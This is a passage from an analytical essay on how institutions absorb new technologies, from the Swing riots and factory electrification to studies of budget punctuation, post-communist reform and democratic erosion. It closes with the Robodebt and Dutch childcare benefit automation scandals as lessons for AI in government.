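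The effect also depended on whether labourers had other ways to make a living. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing centre, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land where labourers had kept animals. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive because their soil method did not work well on smaller groups of parishes.

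Soldiers put down the riots, and judges passed 252 death sentences, though only 19 men were executed. The riots may still have slowed mechanisation. *Rage Against the Machines*, a 2017 working paper from the same project, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas where people rioted. This claim does not appear in the published article's conclusions, so it deserves less weight.

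### Eight decades of reform

Britain adapted its institutions to industrial society through a long series of laws.

| Year | Law | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Health and Morals of Apprentices Act | Limited apprentices in textile mills to 12 hours a day, with no paid inspectors |
| 1819 | Cotton Mills and Factories Act | Banned children under nine from cotton mills |
| 1832 | Reform Act | Extended the vote to about one in five men in England and Wales |
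| 1833 | Factory Act | Limited children's hours in most textile mills and created four inspectors |
| 1834 | Poor Law Amendment Act | Aimed to make able-bodied people enter a workhouse to get relief |
| 1847 | Ten Hours Act | Limited the working day of women and teenagers in textile mills |
| 1867 | Second Reform Act | Gave the vote to many working men in towns |
| 1871 | Trade Union Act | Gave unions a secure legal status |
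| 1884 | Third Reform Act | Gave the vote to many farm labourers |

The early factory laws accomplished little because nobody was paid to enforce them. The first professional inspectors came 31 years after the first of these laws, and they could report on what they saw and propose improvements.

The Swing riots contributed to the first extension of the vote, in 1832. In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck find that places exposed to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831. But the labourers who had rioted did not get the vote in 1832, and in 1834 parliament made poor relief harsher. Most of them had to wait until 1884 to vote, a delay that a history of only the steady sequence of laws would miss.

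Britain came close to a sudden break in May 1832, when the House of Lords was blocking the Reform Act. Campaigners urged people to exchange their banknotes for gold, and savers withdrew more than £1 million from the Bank of England within days. The Lords gave way, and the run stopped. Reform was gradual partly because people with power feared what would happen if they refused it.

### Why factories needed forty years to use electricity

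Electricity spread through American factories without a comparable revolt against electric motors. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. The economist Paul David shows in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. They did not provide half until the early 1920s.

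Usable electric motors existed well before 1900, so the delay came mainly from how factories were organised. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the power from the shafts to each machine. Owners built factories several storeys high to keep the machines close to the engine. When they first bought electric motors, most replaced the engine but kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed the work little.

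The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy shafts, so they could be lighter, single-story buildings. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one for repairs while the others ran. But this required new buildings, and engineers and managers had to learn how to design and run them. An owner whose old factory still made money had little reason to tear it down. Many new factories went up in the 1920s, and David links about half of that decade's acceleration in manufacturing productivity to the spread of electric motors.

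Organisation and the price of electricity both contributed to the delay. Electricity was expensive until power companies built larger stations, so some owners were right to wait even if they understood the new layout. But with cheap power, a factory that kept its shafts would still have missed most of the benefits.

Regulation of the power companies also came in steps, with a financial crash between them. New York and Wisconsin set up commissions to regulate the companies in 1907. Large holding companies then bought local suppliers across many states, beyond the reach of any one commission. Samuel Insull's group, one of the largest, collapsed in 1932 and ruined many small investors. In 1935 Congress passed a law that broke up such groups. Customers had electricity throughout, because the local companies kept running after their owners failed.

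### How long absorption took

The three histories do not give one standard interval, but in each of them wide use took decades.

| Technology | First working version | Wide use | Main institutional changes | Steps or breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | About 1450 | Presses in 205 cities by 1500, mass pamphlets by 1520 | Protestant churches from the 1520s | A sudden split in the church, slower change elsewhere |
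| Steam and mechanised textiles | Watt's engine in 1776, power loom in 1785 | 1830s | Factory, poor relief and voting laws from 1802 to 1884 | Mostly steps, with local riots and a near break in 1832 |
| Electricity | Power stations from 1882 | Half of US factory power by the early 1920s | State regulation from 1907, federal law in 1935 | Mostly steps, with a financial crash in 1932 |

These intervals are close to the half-century that Perez gives each technological revolution, and they matter to the argument that AI is a normal technology that will take decades to spread. But they depend on the starting date, which someone can choose to make AI look slow or fast. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and counting from then would make steam's interval more than a century. AI has had about 70 years counting from the first research programmes of the 1950s, but only four counting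 from the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

As with the reforms in Japan and China, historians picked these cases knowing how they ended, so three successes can't show how likely success was at the start.

### What could shorten the interval for AI

AI is much easier to distribute than a printed book or a steam engine. In the 1500s, carrying and insuring 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days, according to Dittmar. Printers also kept the method of casting type largely secret until 1540. A software company can give millions of people a new model on the day it is finished, and most offices already have the computers they need to use it.

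AI may also be able to do some of the adapting. American factories had to wait for engineers who understood the new layout, but an AI system could help redesign an insurance office's procedures, convert its old records and train its staff. That would remove part of the delay David describes, but not all of it, because managers still have to agree to the new design. An insurer that gives every clerk an AI assistant but keeps the same forms and approvals has done roughly what factory owners did when they replaced the steam engine and kept the shafts.

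Law, liability and trust are harder to speed up. AI can draft a factory act in minutes, but legislators still have to agree on it, and inspectors have to visit the factories. Courts often decide who must pay for a new kind of accident only after several have led to lawsuits. Insurers need years of claims to set prices with confidence. People learn whether to trust a system partly by seeing how it behaves when something goes wrong, and serious failures may be rare.

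Faster adoption could make it harder for institutions to adjust. Suppose a technology takes 50 years to reach wide use and parliament needs 30 years to regulate it properly. The rules would be in place 20 years before most people depended on the technology. If AI reached wide use in five years and the rules still took 30, people would depend on it for 25 years without proper rules. These numbers are invented, but this kind of lag causes failure in models of rate-induced tipping.

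Haste can also lock in poor choices. *Why do we need social singularity?* cites Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a commercial dispute over railway track width. Early decisions about AI, such as whether developers publish their models, could likewise become hard to reverse. Electricity spread slowly, which at least let factory owners learn from one another's mistakes before most of them rebuilt.

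The paper also predicts organised resistance to AI, citing the Luddites and the Swing riots. Major technologies don't always provoke violence, though, and electric motors led to nothing like these English revolts. The paper points out that the workers affected now are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Hollywood's screenwriters, for example, struck in 2023 partly over AI and won limits on its use. The paper also predicts that the pace of change will differ between countries, and suggests that the European Union's stronger social protections may help it absorb job losses.

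Threshing machines took away the main winter work of a large group of people within a couple of decades and created few new jobs for them. Caprettini and Voth compared English parishes and found that the riots were worst where there was no industry nearby. If AI replaces one kind of office work, the people who lose their jobs may find others in the same city, but if it replaces many kinds at once, moving to a different job will help much less, and the English evidence would suggest a greater risk of violence.

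## What large samples of budgets, reforms and states show

Studies that count every case, such as every budget line or every declining democracy, avoid much of the bias that comes from picking historical cases with known endings. The studies here cover policy changes, post-communist reforms, political regimes and whole states. None directly counts sudden catastrophic failures, so each gives only partial evidence about institutions under pressure from AI.

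### Long pauses and large jumps in American policy

Between 1939 and 1950 Congress made only two very minor changes to Social Security, the American public pension, even though members introduced 54 bills on it in 1941 alone and Presidents Roosevelt and Truman both asked for reform. A larger scheme would also have brought in contributions years before most of the pensions came due. Then in August 1950 Truman signed a law that raised benefits by 77 percent and covered far more people. Inflation-adjusted spending, which had grown by 3 percent in the previous fiscal year, grew by 25 percent in the next and 37 percent in the one after that.

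In *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (2003), Jones, Sulkin and Larsen tested whether this pattern is general, using 15 data sets with 305,486 observations in total. The data covered budgets, laws, hearings, news coverage, elections and the stock market. They expected institutions with more friction, where decisions are harder to reach, to show longer pauses and larger jumps.

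They measured the pattern with kurtosis, which is high when changes include many tiny movements and a few huge ones. It is the average of each change's distance from the mean raised to the fourth power, divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution, the bell curve that results when many small independent influences add up, has a kurtosis of 3. If governments responded in proportion to thousands of unrelated social problems, policy changes should roughly follow a normal distribution.

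Suppose a government has 100 budget lines. In one year, half of them grow by 7 percent and half shrink by 7 percent, which gives a kurtosis of 1. In another year, 98 lines don't change, one grows by 50 percent and one shrinks by 50 percent. The variance is almost the same in both years, but the kurtosis in the second is 50.

Every American series had a kurtosis above 3.

| Series | Cost of a decision | Kurtosis |
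|---|---|---|
| House elections | Low | 3.7 |
| Senate elections | Low | 4.5 |
| Presidential elections | Low | 5.9 |
| Dow Jones share index, daily | Low | 7.6 |
| New York Times stories | Low | 10.2 |
| Executive orders | Medium | 9.8 |
| Specialist press stories on Congress | Medium | 23.5 |
| Laws passed | Medium | 23.8 |
| Senate hearings | Medium | 28.4 |
| House hearings | Medium | 29.3 |
| Total federal spending, 1800–1994 | High | 59.6 |
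| Spending authority by category, 1947–2000 | High | 85.3 |

The averages rise from about 6 for the low-cost group to 23 for the medium group and 72 for budgets. Within the groups, scores don't always follow the expected order. Passing a law is much harder than holding a hearing, yet laws scored lower than hearings. Jones and colleagues expected House elections to be the most punctuated of the three kinds of election, but House elections scored lowest.

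Because a few extreme values can dominate kurtosis, the researchers also fitted curves to the largest changes in each series. By this measure, laws were more prone to extreme changes than hearings, as the theory predicts, and House elections more than presidential ones. Budgets again differed from the rest. Each time the size of a budget increase doubled, the number of increases that large roughly halved, so very large ones were rare but not extraordinarily so. In a bell curve, by contrast, changes more than four standard deviations above the average are about 700 times rarer than those more than two above it.

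Governments also tended to enter new policy fields more abruptly than they left old ones, perhaps because the people who benefit from a programme can slow its removal. This is mildly reassuring for someone worried about AI and public services, but it concerns deliberate cuts by a working government, not breakdowns.

The budget figures track money, while the figures for laws count how many Congress passed on each of 19 topics. The Social Security reform of 1950 would therefore count the same as a small amendment. A high score for laws means that Congress's attention shifted abruptly between topics, not that the laws made large changes.

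### The pattern in other countries

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) extended the test to 32 series from the United States, Denmark and Belgium, none of which had a normal distribution. It also reported L-kurtosis, a related measure that single outliers distort less. A normal distribution has an L-kurtosis of about 0.12, while budgets in all three countries had values between 0.43 and 0.64.

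They concluded that punctuation increases steadily from inputs, such as elections and news, through lawmaking to budgets. Their L-kurtosis figures support only part of that. The American series average 0.26 both for inputs and for lawmaking and other policy processes, so punctuation doesn't increase until the budget stage. In Belgium the average rises from about 0.24 to 0.30, and the increase in Denmark is similarly small. Budgets clearly differ from everything else, but the evidence that each extra hurdle in lawmaking adds to the jumps is much weaker.

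Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, found the same kind of heavy tail in budget changes in many Western democracies, under both parliaments and presidents. Local budgets were less punctuated than national ones, and differences between countries matched differences in their formal institutions. But the comparison between countries uses national budgets from only seven of them, too few to separate the effect of vetoes from that of other differences between the countries.

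Jensen's *Policy Punctuations in Mature Welfare States* used welfare data from 18 Western countries between 1971 and 2002. Friction explained part of the variation in abrupt change, and programme type explained another part. Pension and unemployment schemes under the same parliament may therefore respond differently to pressure from AI.

Chinese budgets are hard to explain by vetoes alone. Chan and Zhao reported in 2016 that they were more punctuated than those of democracies, although China's leaders face fewer formal obstacles. They attributed this to poor information. Without a free press or competitive elections, leaders may learn of a problem only after it has become too large for a small correction. AI could improve the information that reaches a government without removing any vetoes.

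### Is friction really the cause?

The heavy tail in budget changes could come from disasters instead of politics. American spending on disaster relief, for example, jumps after a hurricane and soon falls again, without creating a new political settlement. Epp and Baumgartner (2014), in *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?*, checked how much this matters, using 66 categories of federal spending from 1947 to 2012. They ranked all the annual changes and counted the top and bottom tenths as punctuations.

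Between 17 and 54 percent of these punctuations were temporary, depending on how quickly and completely a change had to reverse to count. Under the preferred definition, which required at least half the change to disappear within four years, 279 of 726 were temporary. Disaster relief had 37 punctuations, 17 of them temporary, while Social Security had only one punctuation in the whole period. Spending on space flight rose sharply for the Apollo moon programme and then fell a long way, but never returned to its earlier level.

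Removing the nine categories with the most temporary punctuations lowered the budget's L-kurtosis only from 0.62 to 0.56, so temporary responses to events such as hurricanes and farm crises explain only part of the heavy tail. But more than a third of the large changes in this sample did not last, so using large changes as evidence of institutional breaks still requires checking whether they lasted.

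Epp and Baumgartner also looked for conditions that make punctuations more likely. Each additional agency involved in a category raised the odds of a punctuation by about 4 percent, so going from one agency to 27 would nearly triple them. Large changes were rarer when the parties in the House were further apart. Both results fit some version of the friction theory, but the model as a whole had little predictive power.

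Another problem is that the pressure on governments may itself come in bursts. Desmarais (2019), in *Punctuated Equilibrium or Incrementalism in Policymaking*, found that the variance of inputs such as public opinion differs between periods, which makes the usual comparison with a normal distribution misleading. Suppose a government responds perfectly to its problems, and its budget changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percent in nine years out of ten and 20 percent in the tenth. Pooling all the years gives a kurtosis of about 25, slightly higher than the figure for American laws, even though the government has no friction.

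This objection is weaker against comparisons within a country, since Congress and the newspapers face the same wars and recessions. Such events could still explain why budgets differ from other series, because a war changes military spending more directly than it changes the number of hearings on transport.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that heavy tails can also come from cascades, in which people copy one another, and their method can't separate cascades from friction. Stock trading, for example, involves very little of the bargaining that slows a legislature, yet daily returns had a kurtosis of 7.6. Extreme days were most common between 1921 and 1946, a period that includes the crash of 1929. People who sell in a panic are reacting to other sellers, so making it easier to sell would not necessarily calm the panic.

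Annual figures also miss slow transformation. A programme that grows by 8 percent a year doubles in nine years without a large change in any single year. A finding that most large annual changes are punctuations is therefore not evidence that most large changes over a decade happen that way. *How budgets change* (Segal and Baumgartner, 2024) points out that nearly all tests of the theory discard the order of events, and instead looks for several years of change in the same direction.

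A crisis can delay change in policies unrelated to it. Extreme budget shifts usually follow crises, according to *The shape of the budget. European countries' public expenditure through crises* (Cavalieri, 2025), but a crisis also draws attention away from other subjects. *Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change* (2019) covers social, environmental and morality policy in 13 European countries from 1980 to 2013. During economic crises, punctuations (sudden, large policy changes) became rarer in fields far from the economy, but those that occurred tended to be particularly extreme. If AI caused mass unemployment, parliaments might spend several years on jobs and benefits while the rules for courts or medical licensing went out of date.

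### Fast and slow reform after communism

Budgets show how governments change policy in normal times. The end of communism forced more than two dozen countries to replace most of their economic institutions within a few years. Because they did so at different speeds, these countries are the closest thing to a large sample of rapid and gradual transformation.

In 1996 Martha de Melo, Cevdet Denizer and Alan Gelb compared 26 formerly communist countries for the World Bank. Those that had gone furthest in freeing prices and trade tended to have lower inflation and return to growth sooner. In a 2016 report for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, Oleh Havrylyshyn, Xiaofan Meng and Marian Tupy likewise found that fast reformers ended up richer and freer.

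But fast reformers had other advantages. Estonia and Poland were close to rich markets and could expect to join the European Union, while several slower reformers, including Tajikistan, fought civil wars. Growth can also make reform easier, so reform and growth may each cause the other. Uzbekistan, which reformed slowly, had one of the mildest recessions in the former Soviet Union.

In a 2000 article, the economist Vladimir Popov concluded that starting conditions and the strength of state institutions explained the depth of the recessions much better than the speed of reform did. Debate over the speed of reform continued, and in 2006 Sergio Godoy and Joseph Stiglitz found that faster privatisation went with slower growth and that good legal institutions mattered a great deal.

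A 2011 survey by Jan Babecký and Nauro Campos collected more than 300 estimates of the effect of reform on growth from 43 studies. About a third were positive and statistically significant, a third were negative and significant, and a third were not significant. Studies that controlled for institutions and starting conditions were less likely to report a clear benefit. Anyone who cites one of these estimates as proof that institutions should change quickly or slowly has probably chosen it from a set that includes the opposite result.

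### Privatisation and deaths

Growth figures can also hide harm to people who lose from a reform. In a 2009 *Lancet* paper comparing post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002, David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee estimated that mass privatisation raised death rates among men aged 15 to 59 by 12.8 percent in the short term. They defined mass privatisation as moving at least a quarter of large state firms into private hands within two years, through vouchers or giveaways to insiders.

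Unemployment may partly explain the link between privatisation and deaths, since Soviet-type firms often provided health care and other services as well as wages. The link was weaker in countries where more people belonged to a church, union, club or other social organisation, and it was no longer statistically significant where more than 45 percent did.

John Earle and Scott Gehlbach replied that the result weakened or disappeared when they recalculated the privatisation measure, allowed a short delay before policy could affect deaths, or accounted for each country's existing mortality trend. They also found no evidence that Russian regions with more privatisation had larger increases in deaths in the early 1990s.

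Both sides worked with few countries and rough dates, so later researchers compared towns. In 2017 Aytalina Azarova and colleagues published a study of 30 Russian towns that each depended on one main industry. Interviewers asked nearly 14,000 residents about their own lives and when their relatives had died. After adjustment for differences such as smoking, drinking and poverty, the death rate among working-age men was 13 percent higher in towns that privatised quickly than in towns that privatised slowly. The uncertainty range for that figure was 1 to 26 percent.

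The comparison between towns is more convincing than the one between countries, because all the towns had the same national government, currency and alcohol laws. But it relies on people's memories, and officials did not choose at random which factories to privatise first. A town whose factory was already failing might have privatised sooner and had more deaths anyway. Fast privatisation probably did these men some harm, but how much is uncertain.

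The finding about social organisations resembles Caprettini and Voth's finding that labourers in English parishes near a manufacturing town rioted less over threshing machines. In both cases the damage seems to have depended on what else people could rely on. The same could be true in a town whose largest employer replaces its office staff with AI.

### How democracies decline

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) asks thousands of experts to rate countries on features such as fair elections and press freedom. Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg used its data in *A third wave of autocratization is here* (2019) to list every substantial decline in democracy from 1900 to 2017. They defined a substantial decline as a loss of at least 0.1 on an index from 0 to 1, and found 217 in 109 countries.

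In earlier decades, military coups and foreign invasions accounted for many of these declines. Since the mid-1990s, about 70 percent have come through erosion, in which leaders gain power legally and then gradually weaken the courts, the press and the opposition while still holding elections. In Hungary, a standard example, the government rewrote the constitution, changed the electoral rules and extended its influence over the media, all through votes in parliament.

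For most democracies, gradual decline is a much more common danger than sudden overthrow, and it is no milder. V-Dem's 2025 report counted 45 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2024 and 19 that were becoming more democratic. Of those 45, 27 had been democracies when the decline began, and only nine of those remained democracies.

How often democracies recover from decline depends heavily on what counts as recovery. Vanessa Boese and colleagues reported in 2021 that only one in five democracies avoided breakdown once a decline had begun. Marina Nord and colleagues later counted declines that were reversed soon afterwards, even if democracy had broken down first. They found that about half of all declines since 1900 were reversed in this way, and nearly three quarters of those in the past 30 years. The two findings are compatible because a country can lose its democracy and regain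 it a few years later.

Researchers dispute the measurements of democratic decline. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that more objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections, show little worldwide decline. They suggested that the experts who rate countries may have become more pessimistic, perhaps because of the news. V-Dem researchers answered that such indicators miss the subtle methods modern leaders use. The dispute is hard to settle because a leader who skews media coverage and electoral districts may still lose occasionally.

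The 70 percent figure also depends partly on which countries are in the sample. Coups remain common where the state is weak. Soldiers seized power in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon between 2020 and 2023. An established democracy adopting AI therefore has a different base rate from a country whose army has already taken power twice.

### How often states end

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues asked whether states become more fragile with age. They examined hundreds of states that existed before 1800 using survival analysis, a method doctors use to study the risk of death at each age. The risk that a state would end in a given year rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off.

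This gives some support to Tainter's idea that societies accumulate burdens over time. But an earlier study by Samuel Arbesman, from 2011, found no effect of age on an empire's risk of ending. The lifespans of 41 ancient empires, averaging about 220 years, fitted a constant yearly risk. Scheffer and colleagues had a much larger sample, so their result deserves more weight, though historians often have to guess when an ancient state began.

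A state can also end without collapsing. A new dynasty might keep the old tax collectors, and a conqueror might keep the courts. An analysis that records only the year each state ended can't distinguish these cases from those in which cities and writing were lost, or show whether the decline before the end was slow or sudden.

Modern states seldom disappear. Tanisha Fazal counted 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000. Of these, 66 died, mostly through violence, but very few did so after 1945, when conquest became much less common. Serious breakdowns within surviving states are more frequent, and most of the countries affected keep their seat at the United Nations throughout. In a typical year, a civil war, a mass killing or an abrupt regime collapse begins in roughly one country in fifty, by the broad definition of the Political Instability Task Force, a research group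 funded by the US government.

Peter Turchin, Daniel Hoyer and colleagues have built a database of societies, ancient to modern, that entered a period of crisis. In *End Times* (2023), Turchin summarised about 100 cases. Three quarters ended in revolution, civil war or both, and in about 60 percent the state disappeared through conquest or disintegration. Only a few societies came through with reform and little bloodshed. His examples include Britain in the 1830s and 1840s, when the Chartists campaigned for the vote, and Russia in the 1860s, when it freed its serfs.

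These figures are much more alarming than Fazal's because the database records societies already in serious trouble. A government that reformed early enough to avoid a crisis may never appear in it. For example, if 100 recorded crises ended 60 states, but another 200 societies faced similar pressure and reformed quietly, the rate among all societies under pressure would be 20 percent, not 60. Nobody knows how many quiet cases there were. Hoyer and colleagues also stress how much the outcomes vary, and found no typical crisis with predictable consequences.

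### Two readings of friction for AI

The friction finding suggests that corrections will become larger if AI only adds problems, but smaller and more frequent if AI also speeds up the institution's response.

The engineers' licensing board illustrates what separates these outcomes. Suppose it starts work on new rules only after 20 problems have accumulated, then takes two years to agree on them. With four new problems a year, it changes its rules every seven years and has 28 problems to fix each time. If AI doubles the rate of new problems, the board changes its rules every four and a half years and has 36 to fix. If AI also lets staff alert the board at 10 problems and halves the time it takes to agree, the board changes its rules about every two and a quarter years and has 18 to fix.

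In this invented example, a faster build-up of problems makes reforms larger only because the board takes time to agree. If it could act the moment it reached 20 problems, AI would make reforms more frequent but no larger. The time needed for agreement therefore deserves more attention than it usually gets in discussions of AI in government.

Jones and colleagues divide the costs of a decision into types that AI would affect differently. Information costs are the costs of finding out what someone wants to know, and cognitive costs come from failing to notice that a decision is needed. AI could reduce both, for example by reading every complaint an agency receives. It would help less with bargaining between people who can block a decision. An assistant can draft many compromises quickly, but an engineers' association that profits from the old rules can reject them all.

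In the 1940s, officials, commissions and two presidents already knew that Social Security needed reform, but Congress did not agree, so better information would probably have changed little. In the Chinese system, whose budgets Chan and Zhao studied, leaders could act quickly but learned about problems late. AI seems more likely to make change more gradual in a system like China's, provided local officials don't use it to produce more convincing false reports.

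This evidence makes the first reading more plausible for legislatures and other bodies with many vetoes, and the second more plausible for agencies that can change their own procedures. Executive orders are consistent with this, since an order needs only one signature and kurtosis for orders was less than half that for laws. But the American L-kurtosis figures for orders and laws are identical, and the evidence comes from institutions that were not using AI.

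Lower friction would also carry risks. A veto that delays a pension reform for a decade can also delay a leader who wants to take over the courts, so a state that removed its vetoes to keep up with AI could make democratic erosion easier. The stock market shows that decisions can be easy to make and still come in violent bursts. If hundreds of agencies used similar AI systems to read the same signals, they might all cut spending or suspend payments in the same week.

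Jones and colleagues compare slow institutions to forests where nobody lets small fires burn, so fuel builds up for a large one. They suggest that regular disruption may help a system avoid catastrophe. A licensing board could apply this by reviewing its rules every year, even if no one has complained.

### Data that could tell the readings apart

No published series yet covers enough AI-using institutions for long enough to settle the question, and a few dozen agencies observed for five years would give mostly noise. Kurtosis alone would be a poor test because it can rise when a budget becomes more stable. In the example of 100 budget lines, leaving out one of the two large changes would raise the kurtosis from 50 to about 97.

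A better study would compare an agency's workload with its responses. For a benefits office, researchers could record weekly claims and complaints alongside changes in staffing, procedures and spending. If AI lowers friction, the office's responses should start to track its workload more closely. If AI mainly adds pressure, the workload will change faster while the responses stay flat and then jump. This comparison would also address the objection that the pressure itself comes in bursts.

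Differences in when agencies adopt AI could help too. American states are introducing systems at different times to check food-stamp applications, so researchers could compare the change in early adopters with the change in states that have not yet started, much as Bai and Jia compared Chinese prefectures. States with high error rates face penalties and may therefore buy the software first, so researchers would have to account for the possibility that these states would have improved anyway.

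*Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change* recommends measuring ordinary variation separately from the weight of the extremes, because the two can move in opposite directions and a single score can miss this. For example, an office could make more small adjustments every month and still have worse emergencies. Researchers would also need to follow each large change for several years to see whether it lasted.

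The most useful addition to these datasets would be a record of whether each institution kept working. Budget data show that Social Security spending rose by 71 percent in two years, but not whether pensioners got their cheques on time. Databases of states record the end of a government but often don't track the courts and tax offices beneath it. For a benefits agency that adopts AI, the most useful figures would be the share of payments that arrive on time during each large change and the number of days the agency needs to recover when payments are late.

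## What AI and automated decisions have done to working institutions

Few agencies publish records of late payments or recovery times, so the fullest accounts of what automation does inside a working institution come from official inquiries into failures. Two of the best documented cases are welfare scandals in Australia and the Netherlands, where automated systems harmed people for years while the agencies kept operating. The American stock market, by contrast, broke down and recovered within one afternoon in May 2010. The software in all three cases was much simpler than the AI of 2026, and the most damaging part of the Australian system was a simple division calculation.

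### Robodebt

Australia calculates income support by the fortnight, based on what a person earned in that fortnight. Officials had long compared the incomes people declared with the annual figures employers sent to the tax office, and picked out the roughly 20,000 files a year with the largest differences. A compliance officer then read each file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, made the employer supply exact pay records. Any demand for repayment came only after these steps.

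The scheme Australians came to call Robodebt removed most of the officer's work. The royal commission that investigated it explains the method in its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Software compared the two sets of figures, and people had to explain any difference online. If someone didn't reply, or confirmed the annual figure, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in question. If the average exceeded what a benefit recipient could earn, the software recorded an overpayment and could add a 10 percent penalty.

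Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and lived on benefits for the other half. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year. The software divides this by 26 and counts A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including the 13 when the person earned nothing, then issues a demand to repay the benefits from those 13 fortnights.

After a trial with about 1,000 people, the scheme launched in full in September 2016. The agency began sending 20,000 letters a week, as many cases as its officers used to review in a year. People had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the agency's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to make people respond online. In trials the year before, only about 40 percent of people had made contact. By late January 2017, averaging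 had produced debts for 99,404 people, about three quarters of those who had gone through the online system.

By Christmas 2016, newspapers were widely reporting wrong debts. In the commission's view, the government should have dropped the scheme or changed it drastically in early 2017, but the scheme continued for almost three more years despite repeated warnings.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
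| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advised that averaging might not fit the law | Officials left averaging out of the cabinet proposal and wrote that it needed no new law |
| December 2016 | A national welfare council described wrong debts and unfair penalties | Ministers defended the scheme |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether it was legal | Officials supplied new advice in its favour, and his report raised no legal objection |
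| Over several years | Tribunal members cancelled debts that rested on averaging alone | The agency corrected those cases and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm drafted advice that the law did not permit averaging | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, reached a similar view | The government settled a court case and stopped in November |

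The Ombudsman's investigation probably prolonged the scheme, because ministers cited his report as proof that nothing was wrong. The tribunal reached the right answer several times, but it didn't publish decisions made at that level, so other people couldn't use them in their own cases.

The Australian government expected its Robodebt scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Instead, it repaid A$746 million to some 381,000 people and cancelled debts that others had not yet paid. A further settlement in 2025 brought total redress to about A$2.4 billion, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*, which reports that more than 440,000 people were affected. The inquiry linked at least three suicides to the scheme, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*.

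Political consequences came even more slowly. Scott Morrison, the minister who agreed to develop the idea in February 2015, became prime minister in 2018 and lost office in 2022, largely over other matters. The next government appointed the royal commission, which referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). NACC (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading officials who were preparing the 2015 cabinet submission and the other by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that Morrison was one of the six and that the NACC made no such finding against him.

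The software was not solely to blame. People chose to use averaging, and a manual version the agency ran in 2015 also relied on the tax data when people didn't reply. Automation let the agency process more cases and removed the employee most likely to notice that a debt made no sense. It was also a poor way to save labour, because so many people needed help with the online system that the agency had to hire large numbers of temporary staff.

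### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Software had a smaller part in the Dutch case. The tax office used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores without being told why the model had picked them, as Amnesty International described in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), so they had little basis for disagreeing with the model.

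The worst harm came afterwards. From 2012 the tax office treated parents as fraudsters if they filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their share of the costs, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). It stopped their benefit without giving reasons, and a small mistake could mean repaying everything. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple who had to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. Their penalties rose from €30,000 to €170,000 when they fell behind, and the authorities took their two young daughters into care.

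Sources disagree even on how many children were taken from their homes. That article gives 3,104, while DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), published the same month, gives more than 1,600. Neither figure shows how many would have stayed at home if their parents had never received a demand.

The Dutch parliamentary inquiry spread the blame much more widely than news reports, which often blame the algorithm, as NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) does. In the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (roughly "blind to people and justice", 2024), the committee found that parliament had passed laws that erased the difference between fraud and error, and that administrative courts knew how devastating the results were and failed to protect people. The government had also cut the budgets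 of the agencies that ran the benefits, and then counted recovered payments as a return on anti-fraud work, which rewarded officials for finding fraud where there was none.

This account is more convincing than one that blames a rogue algorithm. Without the model, staff applying the same rules would still have ruined people over small mistakes, though perhaps fewer people or different ones. The removed check was therefore mainly legal. Parents could not turn to any authority that would consider whether the punishment fitted the mistake.

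Journalists exposed the scandal in 2018. A first parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month, although its prime minister, Mark Rutte, returned to office after the next election. The second inquiry reported in February 2024 and warned that the patterns behind the scandal were still in place and that more scandals could follow.

The repair operation became a large institution of its own. By January 2024, 68,376 people had come forward, and the government had recognised 33,335 of them as victims, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). Two years later the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Aanbieding Voortgangsrapportage heersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode september* (2026), a progress letter to parliament, reported that officials had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications received by then. Recognised parents had received an average of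 €40,400. But about 9,000 parents were waiting for a committee to calculate further damages, and at its capacity of about 900 cases a year, the last of them would wait ten years. The ministry is steering them towards standard payments, for which it assumes that the demands caused the family's later troubles instead of asking for proof, and it hopes to finish by the end of 2027.

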